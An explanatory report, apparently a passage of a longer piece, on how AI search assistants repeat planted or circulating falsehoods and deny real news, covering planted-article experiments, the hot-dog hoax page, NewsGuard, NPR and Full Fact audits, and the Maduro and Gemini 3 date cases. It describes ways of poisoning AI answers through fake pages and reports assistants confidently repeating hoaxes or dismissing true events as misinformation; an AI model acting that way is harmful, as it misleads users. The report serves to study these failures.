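| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition, so their results reveal little about the false article's effect.

When the false article conflicted with other sources, the models did little of the extra searching a careful researcher would do. GPT-5 searched or opened an article 6.61 times per question with the false article present, compared with 6.45 times with ordinary results. The models' stated confidence also stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so a user could not have used it to spot the wrong answers.

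In one run on the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. More searching might have prevented the error. But GPT-5 sometimes gave the same answer after reading five or six articles, including accurate ones. Fetching more pages would not have helped, because it already had the evidence and weighed it badly. On another question, o1 instead made ten tool calls and then replied that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the answer.

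People did far better with the same search tool. On a random sample of 50 questions from one of the four worlds, they got 98% right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. Shah and Ozgur present this only as a check that the questions were answerable. The sample was small, and the annotators answered each question under both conditions. The researchers put other questions in between, but some annotators may still have remembered what they had read the first time.

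The results come from models with simple instructions and two tools. A commercial assistant may have a more detailed prompt or separate software that checks its sources, and Shah and Ozgur did not test whether such safeguards would help. The instructions did tell the models to be sceptical, warn them that some articles might contain fabrications, and ask them to compare several sources when possible, but this general warning was clearly not enough. Shah and Ozgur also acknowledge that invented articles may be more uniform in style than real web pages, and that a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, graded the answers. All six models they tested came from OpenAI, and the newest is now more than a year old.

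The experiment also doesn't show why the false article was so effective. Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that models give too much weight to whatever comes first. But the article was also detailed and closely matched to the question, and in the penalty example it included an advance warning to disregard the correct figure, so it might have been nearly as effective in fifth place. Running the same test with the article lower down the list would help separate the two explanations. If position is the main cause, shuffling the results before the model reads them might help. If the writing is the main cause, the model needs to get better at detecting when no other source supports an article, and the researchers suggest that developers could train models on tasks of this kind.

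The experiment varied an article's rank but not its age, so it did not directly test how models treat new pages. A real claim from yesterday can be harder to judge because there may be nothing to check it against, whereas the invented worlds always contained enough accurate material to expose the false article.

A bad source may influence a model's answer even when the model has recognized it as bad. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. Another model then judged whether the unreliable source had influenced the summary. In one set of trials, the unreliable source had influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model excluded it completely. Removing a known bad page before the model reads it is therefore probably safer than telling the model to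 ignore it.

### Writing the answer

Someone reading a page of search results can often see that the evidence is thin, for example when the list contains a blog, two forum threads and no outlet they recognise. A written answer hides these signs, as Guerra and colleagues point out, so the assistant has to warn the reader explicitly. In their experiment, only 40 (27%) of the 149 answers that used a planted page's content, with or without a link, included any hedge or caution, such as a remark that no other source confirmed the claim.

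The user's tone affected whether the assistants gave a warning more than it affected whether the page appeared at all. When an answer used planted content, the assistants included a warning 41% of the time after a sceptical question, 25% after an excited one and 16% after a neutral one. People who asked neutrally were therefore the least likely to learn that the answer rested on a single unverified page, even though they need that warning more than sceptical users do.

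In 369 of the 504 answers, the page containing the planted falsehood was on a site with high or medium visibility. The page appeared in 156 of those answers, and the assistant used its content in 149. In 109 answers, or 30% of the 369, it did so without any warning. Some of these answers may have attributed the claim to the page instead of stating it as fact, so the assistant probably accepted the falsehood outright in fewer than 30% of cases. The rate for ordinary news should be lower still, because the researchers chose topics on which almost no other information existed.

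Assistants do much better when somebody has already published a rebuttal. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were better than search engines at not spreading falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Guerra and colleagues also cite earlier research that attributed the Kremlin-linked sites in several chatbots' answers to data voids rather than a deliberate effort to flood the web with disinformation. If this is right, a lack of good pages on a narrow question is a bigger problem than an abundance of bad ones.

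### The hot-dog page and Google's response

A single false page can be enough to mislead an assistant when nothing else has been written on the subject. Thomas Germain put one about hot-dog eating among technology journalists on his website, which he described to On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* as "basically a business card". Nobody else had covered the topic, so his page was the only source when someone asked who the champion was. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results all repeated the false claim.

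According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Anthropic's Claude was the only leading chatbot that did not repeat the story. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* is more careful, and notes that Claude may have been more discerning or just slower to catch on. A single case can't show whether Claude used better judgement and rejected the page, or was lucky because its search engine had not yet found it. If it was lucky, it might have repeated the story a week later.

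At first, some of the other assistants' answers mentioned that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a statement to the page that it was not satire, and for a while the answers presented the contest as real. Such a statement should count for nothing, because a hoaxer would make it as readily as an honest writer.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title with a rival page and failed. Germain told Scientific American that this was probably because the BBC's article and several blog posts had by then repeated the original claim, though the BBC did so to say it was false. If this guess is correct, debunking a false claim can strengthen it when software counts the pages that mention the claim without accounting for whether they support it.

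According to Germain, the false answer lasted for weeks. Gizmodo later found that Google's summary no longer named any champion. When asked the same question, ChatGPT listed well-known technology reporters as hypothetical champions. After further questions, it traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source. When the host of On Point tried the question on air on 27 May, Google's AI called the story a deliberate internet hoax.

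By then, articles about the experiment had filled the void, so this question was much easier than the one Google's AI was given in February. Correcting one answer does not fix the process that produced it. Germain had also invented a list of traffic police famous for hula-hooping, and when the host of Scientific American's podcast searched for it during their interview, Google's AI summary presented the officers as real.

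Companies have more serious reasons to fill a void. Germain told the podcast about a study of questions asking for the best product of some kind. In roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. Gizmodo mentions another of Germain's examples, in which a cannabis gummy brand got AI systems to repeat its false claim that the product had no side effects. Pages like these may be the most detailed ones about a new product, because independent reviewers have not tried it yet.

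In May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies. According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the old definition covered techniques for deceiving users or for manipulating Google's systems into ranking a page highly, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), published on 15 May, reports that the company wanted to make clear the rules apply to all of Google Search. Google says it detects violations through automated systems and, where necessary, human review, and that offending sites may face the usual penalties of ranking lower or disappearing from the results.

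The change may not make much practical difference. Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it was already enforcing (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). If so, the hot-dog page got through while those rules were in force. Germain told On Point that another example of the same trick was easy enough to find on the day of the policy update.

A spam rule is also a slow defence against a page published yesterday. Google has to detect the page before it can demote it, and a false claim about a shooting or a share price can do most of its harm in the first few hours. Automated systems may catch some pages in time, particularly if they resemble earlier spam. But the rule applies to people who try to deceive users or manipulate the search engine. A local reporter who names the wrong suspect in good faith hasn't broken it, and that article may be the only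 one an assistant finds that afternoon.

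## How often do assistants repeat false claims that are circulating now?

The hot-dog page and the red aeroplanes were tests that used subjects nobody else had written about. Several organisations have instead asked chatbots about false claims that were already circulating. The failure rates they report vary widely, partly because they chose different claims, worded their questions differently and defined failure differently.

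### NewsGuard's audits

The longest series of tests comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and keeps a catalogue of false claims. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten false claims spreading online for each round and write three prompts about each. The first asks about the claim neutrally. The second assumes it is true and asks for more details. The third imitates a propagandist who wants the chatbot to write misinformation, and sometimes includes instructions for getting around its safeguards. With 10 or 11 chatbots, a round produces 300 or 330 answers.

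The analysts then sort the answers into three groups. A debunk refutes the claim. In a non-response, the chatbot declines to answer or says there is too little context to judge. Any answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation, even if the chatbot also urges caution.

The best-known result comes from NewsGuard. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard counts both as failures, so the combined failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, and debunks rose from 51% to 65%. Chatbots were now answering questions they used to decline, and they got these wrong slightly more often than right. Among answers that took a position, the share repeating the falsehood rose from about 26% to 35%.

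NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages. This is plausible, but the audit did not compare the same chatbot with search on and off. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also changed their chatbots to decline less often, so search may not be the only cause.

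A bigger problem is that the result depends on which months are compared. NewsGuard's first round, in July 2024, found misinformation in 90 of 300 answers (30%), according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. The 18% a month later was therefore an unusually low starting point. In July 2025, a month before the 35% result, the rate was 20% (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025). Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 would suggest that chatbots had become less likely to repeat falsehoods.

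| Round | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

(The April figures come from NewsGuard's *April 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025).)

Swings like these are expected when each round uses only ten claims, because some claims fool far more chatbots than others. Suppose the failure rate for a single claim is typically 20 points above or below the average. Two rounds with different claims would then typically differ by about 9 points even if the chatbots had not changed. The doubling of false answers might therefore be due to the choice of claims, but the decline in non-responses is too large and steady to be explained that way.

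Results for individual chatbots are based on even less data. Axios reports that in August 2025 Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims most often, at 57%, followed by Perplexity at 47%, and that Claude and Gemini had the lowest rates. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% over the year, but with 30 prompts that is an increase from two answers to five. The overall average gives Inflection's little-used chatbot as much weight as ChatGPT, so it does not describe what a typical user sees.

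The rate has stayed in the same range since. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% in January 2026 for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2. NewsGuard tested the same 11 again in May 2026, but its public summary of that round gives no rate.

NewsGuard profits if AI companies believe their models have a problem with false claims, because it offers to test those models and licenses its database of false claims to the companies. It says its testing has cut failures by two thirds or more (NewsGuard). This commercial interest doesn't make its results wrong, but an independent check would be useful because NewsGuard also picks the claims, writes the prompts and grades the answers.

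A chatbot that looks for reputable sources can still repeat a false report, as one claim from the June 2025 round shows. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes posts alleging that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and secretly flown to Iran during its war with Israel. The evidence was a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24. Flight records showed that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace, and both Flightradar24 and the airline, Cargolux, said so. But the Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had already run the story.

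Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the flight data showed that China had sent military aid, and six said yes. Perplexity's automated account on X told users that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing. Those reports all relied on the same misreading of the flight data, so they amounted to one source. A reporter could settle the matter by contacting the airline, Cargolux. A chatbot can't do that, but it could have looked for a statement from the company.

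### NPR's comparison with search engines

A chatbot that repeats falsehoods may still be better than what its user would otherwise have consulted. Huo reports that NPR tested this with NewsGuard's help in mid-July 2026. The researchers took 15 false narratives that China, Iran or Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each, and asked all 30 of the six chatbots Americans use most: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and collected the AI summaries from the first three.

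NPR checked three things about each AI answer: whether it opened by correctly answering the question or challenging its premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer that did all three as a debunk and one that did none as a complete failure. It called anything in between muddled and did not count it as a success.

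The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI summary rejected the premise.

NPR compared the chatbots and AI summaries with search engines by counting only complete failures. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots did better than the search engines and the AI summaries did worse. If anything, the test favored the search engines, because a page passed if it had one good link, whether or not a real user would have clicked on it.

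Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Google showed a summary for all but three questions, while Bing showed one for fewer than half. Microsoft told NPR that its answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce a summary.

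Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and unlike normal use, and that many of the failed answers gave useful context and links. The first point limits what the result means but doesn't refute it. If one query in 10,000 (an invented figure) concerns a state-backed falsehood and the assistant fails on a quarter of those, only one query in 40,000 goes wrong this way, but the people who ask about such falsehoods still have a one in four chance of a bad answer. Rare questions are also the most likely to fall into a data void.

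A muddled answer can still contain a useful warning. Meta AI wrongly told researchers that the French magazine Le Point had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. The real source was a fake video imitating the magazine. Meta AI's answer did say that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

Few of the claims were new when the chatbots were tested. The oldest had been around for seven months, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked them all. The debunk rate of three quarters therefore mostly measures how chatbots handle falsehoods that someone has already exposed. It would probably be lower on the day a claim first appears. In a working paper, Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable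 ones are scarce.

### Before and after a fact check

The best evidence on how answers change as a claim gets checked comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which published its results in August 2026. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were investigating and put it to several AI models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

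Full Fact recorded 39 entries for major errors in five months, and one entry can cover several models that made mistakes about the same claim. It has not said how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. The 33 entries from before publication describe 60 wrong answers in total, and Grok appears in 23 of those entries.

Most of the errors concerned pictures and video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. ChatGPT took a clip from a video game for real footage of Israeli missile defences. Grok said that a fire near Glasgow Central Station was an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. In other cases, assistants rejected genuine material. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, when only the caption was wrong.

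Many answers improved once the fact check was published. All three models that had accepted the Ryanair picture now rejected it. The two that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election victory party also rejected that claim. Grok corrected itself about an AI-generated image of burning ambulances, and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself about an invented confrontation in the House of Commons. Both referred to Full Fact's articles.

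Other errors remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still treated a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models, still called the market fire AI-generated and gave the wrong date for a video of a London march. Grok still accepted as real an AI-generated protest video and a fake picture of people forming a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

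Grok also replaced one error with another. When asked whether Keir Starmer had banned the mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, it correctly answered no but attributed an invented quotation to Mamdani. After the fact check, its answer omitted the quotation but incorrectly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

Full Fact's account is too incomplete to show how often a fact check worked. It describes about ten wrong answers that the models later corrected and six that they repeated, but doesn't give the outcome for the other 44 or so. If the models corrected all of those, about 10% of the errors persisted. If the 16 described cases are typical, the figure is nearer 40%.

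Some of the improvement may also be due to chance rather than the fact checks, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose a chatbot gets certain questions wrong half the time at random. If researchers ask it again only the questions it got wrong, about half the new answers will be right, even if nobody has published anything new. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a separate project, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and found inconsistent answers, though not often. Those questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Chance is a much less likely explanation when Grok or Gemini cited the new article. Asking each question several times before and after publication would separate chance from the effect of the fact checks.

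OpenAI and Google both objected to the test. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used a connection meant for software developers, not the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. If the models couldn't open the posts, their errors about pictures may have been guesses based on the text around the links. That is a poor excuse for answering confidently, because the models could have replied that they had not seen the pictures.

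Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had published its articles and contacted the company. By then the answers were online, so the check can't show how the website would have answered on the day the claims were spreading.

### The president who died of rabies

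AI assistants can repeat even obviously false claims. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President JD Vance, who had also died of it. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the story partly to the Reddit group r/poisonai, whose members invent falsehoods hoping that AI models will pick them up. The false claim that Vance had died of rabies had become one of their favourites.

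According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer gave 7 June as the date of death and cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and a real but unrelated ABC News report. The ABC News citation would have made the answer look better supported to anyone who didn't open the link. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and promised updates, saying that someone had "deliberately tricked" its system.

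The claim was about 18 days old when journalists wrote about the answer on 25 June. Hardly any event would attract more reporters than the death of a US president, so 18 days without coverage from any major outlet was overwhelming evidence that Trump had not died. In a published screenshot, the user asked when Trump had died of rabies, which steered the search towards the hoax. Searching for the latest news about the president would have exposed the hoax at once.

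DuckDuckGo's AI tools use models from other companies, and Dellinger's list of them includes small, inexpensive ones such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano. A larger model might have noticed the contradiction, but one case is not enough to establish that or to estimate how often such answers occur.

### Do people end up misinformed?

The audits measure what chatbots write, which may differ from what users come to believe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured beliefs directly. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the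 four topics and rated the statements again.

Of these people, 1,147 took part in the comparison with search. About half used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the rest used a search engine. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by nearly the same amount. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search users. The other 1,711 people all used GPT-4o, and instructing the model to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing views made no difference to their beliefs.

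The result is reassuring but imprecise. On the scale of the team's statistical model, doing research had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that effect by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The team had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that range on both sides. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

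The topics also make this a weak test for fresh claims, because people have argued about immigration and climate change for decades and the models' training data included a vast amount about both. UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025) acknowledges that the trials covered one country and short sessions with a handful of models, and that newer models may behave differently. Still, the trials are evidence against applying an audit's failure rate to everything people ask. A chatbot can repeat a third of the falsehoods that analysts pick to test it and still leave its users better informed about ordinary political questions.

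### Why the rates differ

An audit's failure rate depends first on which claims it includes. NewsGuard and NPR used only claims that analysts had already proved false and thought worth tracking, not a random sample of what people ask about. Because the set included no true claims, an assistant that called every story false would get a perfect score. In other audits from 2026, NewsGuard found that Claude repeated 15% of pro-Kremlin falsehoods when the questions imitated those of typical users, while Mistral's Le Chat repeated state-sponsored falsehoods about the Iran war half the time. These figures are weak evidence of which chatbot is better, because the audits tested different claims.

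The wording of a question can matter even more. In February 2026 Stanford HAI tested chatbots on multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories. The four leading models in one part of the study got 88% to 96% right. The researchers then changed one detail in each question so that it took something false for granted (a *false premise*), and accuracy fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Spotting the falsehood did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged just 59% but often found the right facts anyway.

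Only a third of NewsGuard's prompts are neutral, compared with half of NPR's and all of Full Fact's. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts by noting that people use chatbots to confirm their beliefs or produce propaganda. But a propagandist who gets a false article on request has not been misled. Someone who asks a neutral question probably has less than a 35% chance of getting a falsehood, though the overall rate can't show how much less.

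The failure rate also depends on how partial answers are counted. In a test of 100 answers about false claims, 60 might debunk the claim, 10 repeat it flatly, 10 repeat it with a warning and 20 decline to judge. The failure rate would be 10% if only flat repetition counts, 20% if repetition with a warning counts too, and 40% if declining also counts. NewsGuard's two headline measures correspond to the 20% and the 40%. Counting declined answers as failures is especially questionable for fresh claims, because "there isn't enough evidence yet" may be the most accurate answer available in the first hours.

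A claim's age is the hardest factor to allow for because audits rarely record it. NewsGuard says in its FAQ that it tests claims in the month they are spreading, and that repeating a test weeks later will probably give different answers because debunks have since appeared. A claim in its audits could therefore be two days old or four weeks old. NPR gives only a date range, from December 2025 to July 2026. Full Fact tied its questions to the publication of its own article, which is more useful, but didn't report how long each claim had been circulating by then. The six days recorded for the Chinese cargo plane claim are a rare exception.

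An average failure rate doesn't show whether chatbots do worse on new claims unless the claims' ages are also reported. Suppose a fifth of the claims in an audit were less than two days old. A failure rate of 30% could mean that chatbots failed on 30% of claims of any age, or that they failed on 60% of the new claims and 22.5% of the older ones. An assistant would need to be much more careful with new claims in the second case, but would gain nothing from treating them differently in the first.

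The failure rate might not fall steadily as a claim ages. In its first hour, a rumour may exist only in a few posts that no search engine has indexed, and an assistant will correctly report that it can find nothing. By the third day, newspapers may have copied it, as they did with the cargo plane, and the assistant will find what look like several good sources. The assistant would then be most likely to repeat the rumour after the copies appear and before the corrections do. Auditors could test this by recording when each claim first appeared, when the first correction came out and when they asked their question.

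## How often do assistants miss or deny events that have just happened?

Audits that test only false claims can't measure how often assistants deny true ones. Much of the evidence on these denials comes from individual cases. The best measurements count wrong answers but don't distinguish between denying an event and failing to find news of it.

### The Maduro raid

ChatGPT and Perplexity both denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro when Wired asked about it, hours after the raid on 3 January 2026. According to CJR, ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Perplexity also suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

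Wired called these answers "expected behavior", because a model's training data ends at a cutoff date. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed. They asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that ChatGPT had searched on 5 January but not two days earlier. Because the companies advertise live search, the Tow Center considers it a product defect when an assistant fails to use it for a simple question about current events.

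The two explanations are compatible. The model's memory was out of date because of its cutoff, and ChatGPT answered from memory because it didn't search. The retest is only moderate evidence that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches, because by 5 January there was far more coverage and OpenAI may have adjusted the system. Asking the question twenty times in the first few hours would have been a better test.

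Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave Wired a different explanation, that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore spent less computing power on the question and may have relied on stale data. If the system flags questions because they sound improbable, it will spend the least computing power on surprising events, which are the ones it most needs to look up. The phrase "late 2025" also suggests that some of Perplexity's information was only weeks old, so a training cutoff was probably not the main problem.

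A chatbot can also find the news and give it too little weight. In a separate test published by the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) no later than 5 January, a reporter asked four chatbots whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but called the reports speculative and rejected the premise. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture, cited several sources and described how both governments had responded.

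### Why it is worse to blame misinformation

An assistant's denial counts against the evidence users already had, while "I don't know" leaves that evidence intact. Suppose someone sees a news alert about the raid, is 80% sure it is true, and thinks the assistant is right nine times out of ten when it confirms or denies a story. A denial should reduce their confidence to about 31% (from odds of 4 to 1 in favour to odds of 4 to 9). "I don't know" should leave it at 80%, provided the assistant says it equally often about true and false stories.

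Blaming misinformation does further damage because it gives the user a reason to distrust the outlet that sent the accurate alert. The user may then dismiss the next accurate report too. CJR similarly warns that such answers can persuade people that someone has manipulated them. But it also calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it mentioned late 2025. That seems too generous, since the same answer stated, without giving a date, that there had been no invasion that resulted in Maduro's capture.

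Gemini made the same kind of mistake in June 2025, when the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked it why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user had got it from science fiction films or misinformation. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, criticises the answer for blaming the user and suggesting that a valid question rested on misinformation.

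The Finnish broadcaster Yle got a very similar answer. The broadcasters in the study asked Gemini this question about 22 times, and it denied the event in at least two of its answers. The event wasn't new, since the astronauts had been in the news for months.

A warning about misinformation helps people if someone has checked the claim and found it false. Gemini's answer to RTP cited no source.

### Gemini 3 and the current date

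The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). When he told the model that the year was 2025, it insisted that this was a trick. Karpathy then showed it articles and images from 2025, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, but it called them fabricated and listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* notes that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

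Some doubt was reasonable while search was off, because anyone can paste a forged article into a chat. But the model had good evidence that 2024 was over, since a model whose data runs through 2024 will almost certainly reach users in 2025 or later.

Similar confusion can occur when search is on. In February 2026 a user posted Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on ordinary questions about current affairs. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model found pages dated 2026 and took them for satire or an alternate reality. On another question, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that it was being tested on future scenarios. It also took the names of newer AI models for speculation. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, because it usually treated the present as a hypothetical and answered within it.

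These anecdotes can't show how often Gemini 3 cast doubt on real news, because people are more likely to post a strange failure than an uneventful success. They also can't show whether later Gemini models still do. Full Fact recorded an error by Gemini 3.1 Pro about the market fire, but that error doesn't show whether they do, because the fire was six years old and the mistake had nothing to do with the current date.

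Experiments on smaller models suggest that telling a model the date may not be enough. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. They asked it what year it was, and they gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" to check whether it was more likely to continue with a past-tense verb or a present or future one. Under the second method, the current year is the first one for which the past tense is less likely. In 13 models tested before any chat training, this year was within about 10 months of the end of the training data on average.

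The team then stated a different year in the instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation. Across 351 years, this changed the model's direct answer 94.6% of the time but the year implied by its grammar only 1.7% of the time. A model may therefore give the correct year when asked and still tend to write about that year as if it were in the future. This resembles Gemini's reasoning, but van Adrichem and colleagues used small open models and did not test whether the mismatch makes a model reject news.

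### A test with same-day news

The best measurement of how assistants handle new events is the Stanford test from February 2026, reported in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected the top 15 stories from each of six BBC News services every day for two weeks. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions per service about specific details such as a figure, a quotation or a place. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions, usually within a day of the story's publication.

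The table also includes results from a smaller test with false premises, which used only four of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Correct, all six languages | Correct, Hindi only | False premises flagged | Correct despite a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 80% | 55% |
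| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

This is a big improvement on earlier systems. On RealTimeQA, a benchmark built from weekly news quizzes, the best systems with search answered about 60% of the questions correctly in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024. The comparison is only approximate because the questions differ.

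The BBC is also a favourable source for such a test because its stories are easy to find online and other outlets usually cover the same events. Claude and GPT-5 almost never cited the BBC, which restricts AI crawlers, but they found most of the answers elsewhere. They might have done much worse on a story that only the BBC had reported.

Multiple choice makes the task easier too. On 6 April 2026 Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions with and without the answer options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 70–71% without them. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro, at about 11 points, and largest for GPT-4o mini, at about 22. The AI models that graded the open answers marked "I could not find this" as wrong, just like a false statement. Some of the lost points may therefore come from assistants admitting they found nothing, which harms users much less than denying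 that an event happened.

The researchers also switched off web search for the US and Canada questions. The chatbots still got 51–61% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Some stories concerned people and places the models already knew, and some questions asked about old facts mentioned in a new story. One Turkish question asked when Keçiören had split from Altındağ to become its own district, a detail from a report on the mayor's resignation.

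The overall scores are therefore higher than the scores for news that a model had to look up. Search added 31 points to GPT-5's accuracy on the US and Canada questions and 46 points to Grok 4's. If each model using search still got every question right that it could answer without search, then GPT-5 answered about 73% of the remaining questions correctly, and Grok 4 about 94%.

The main test can't measure outright denial, because none of the five options was "this did not happen". A chatbot that disbelieved a story still had to pick one of the details. The questions also stated the current date, and the researchers had made search available, which reduces the risk of the failures that Wired and Karpathy encountered. The chatbots usually found a new fact under these favorable conditions, but an ordinary user who asks a vague question with no date may get a worse answer.

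### Why the answers were wrong

Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had not found enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details. These retrieval problems account for 71.5% of the errors.

One BBC Hindi story reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the figure at 10–12% and answered 10%. This reliance on English sources helps explain why every chatbot did worst in Hindi. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made the search engines favour English pages.

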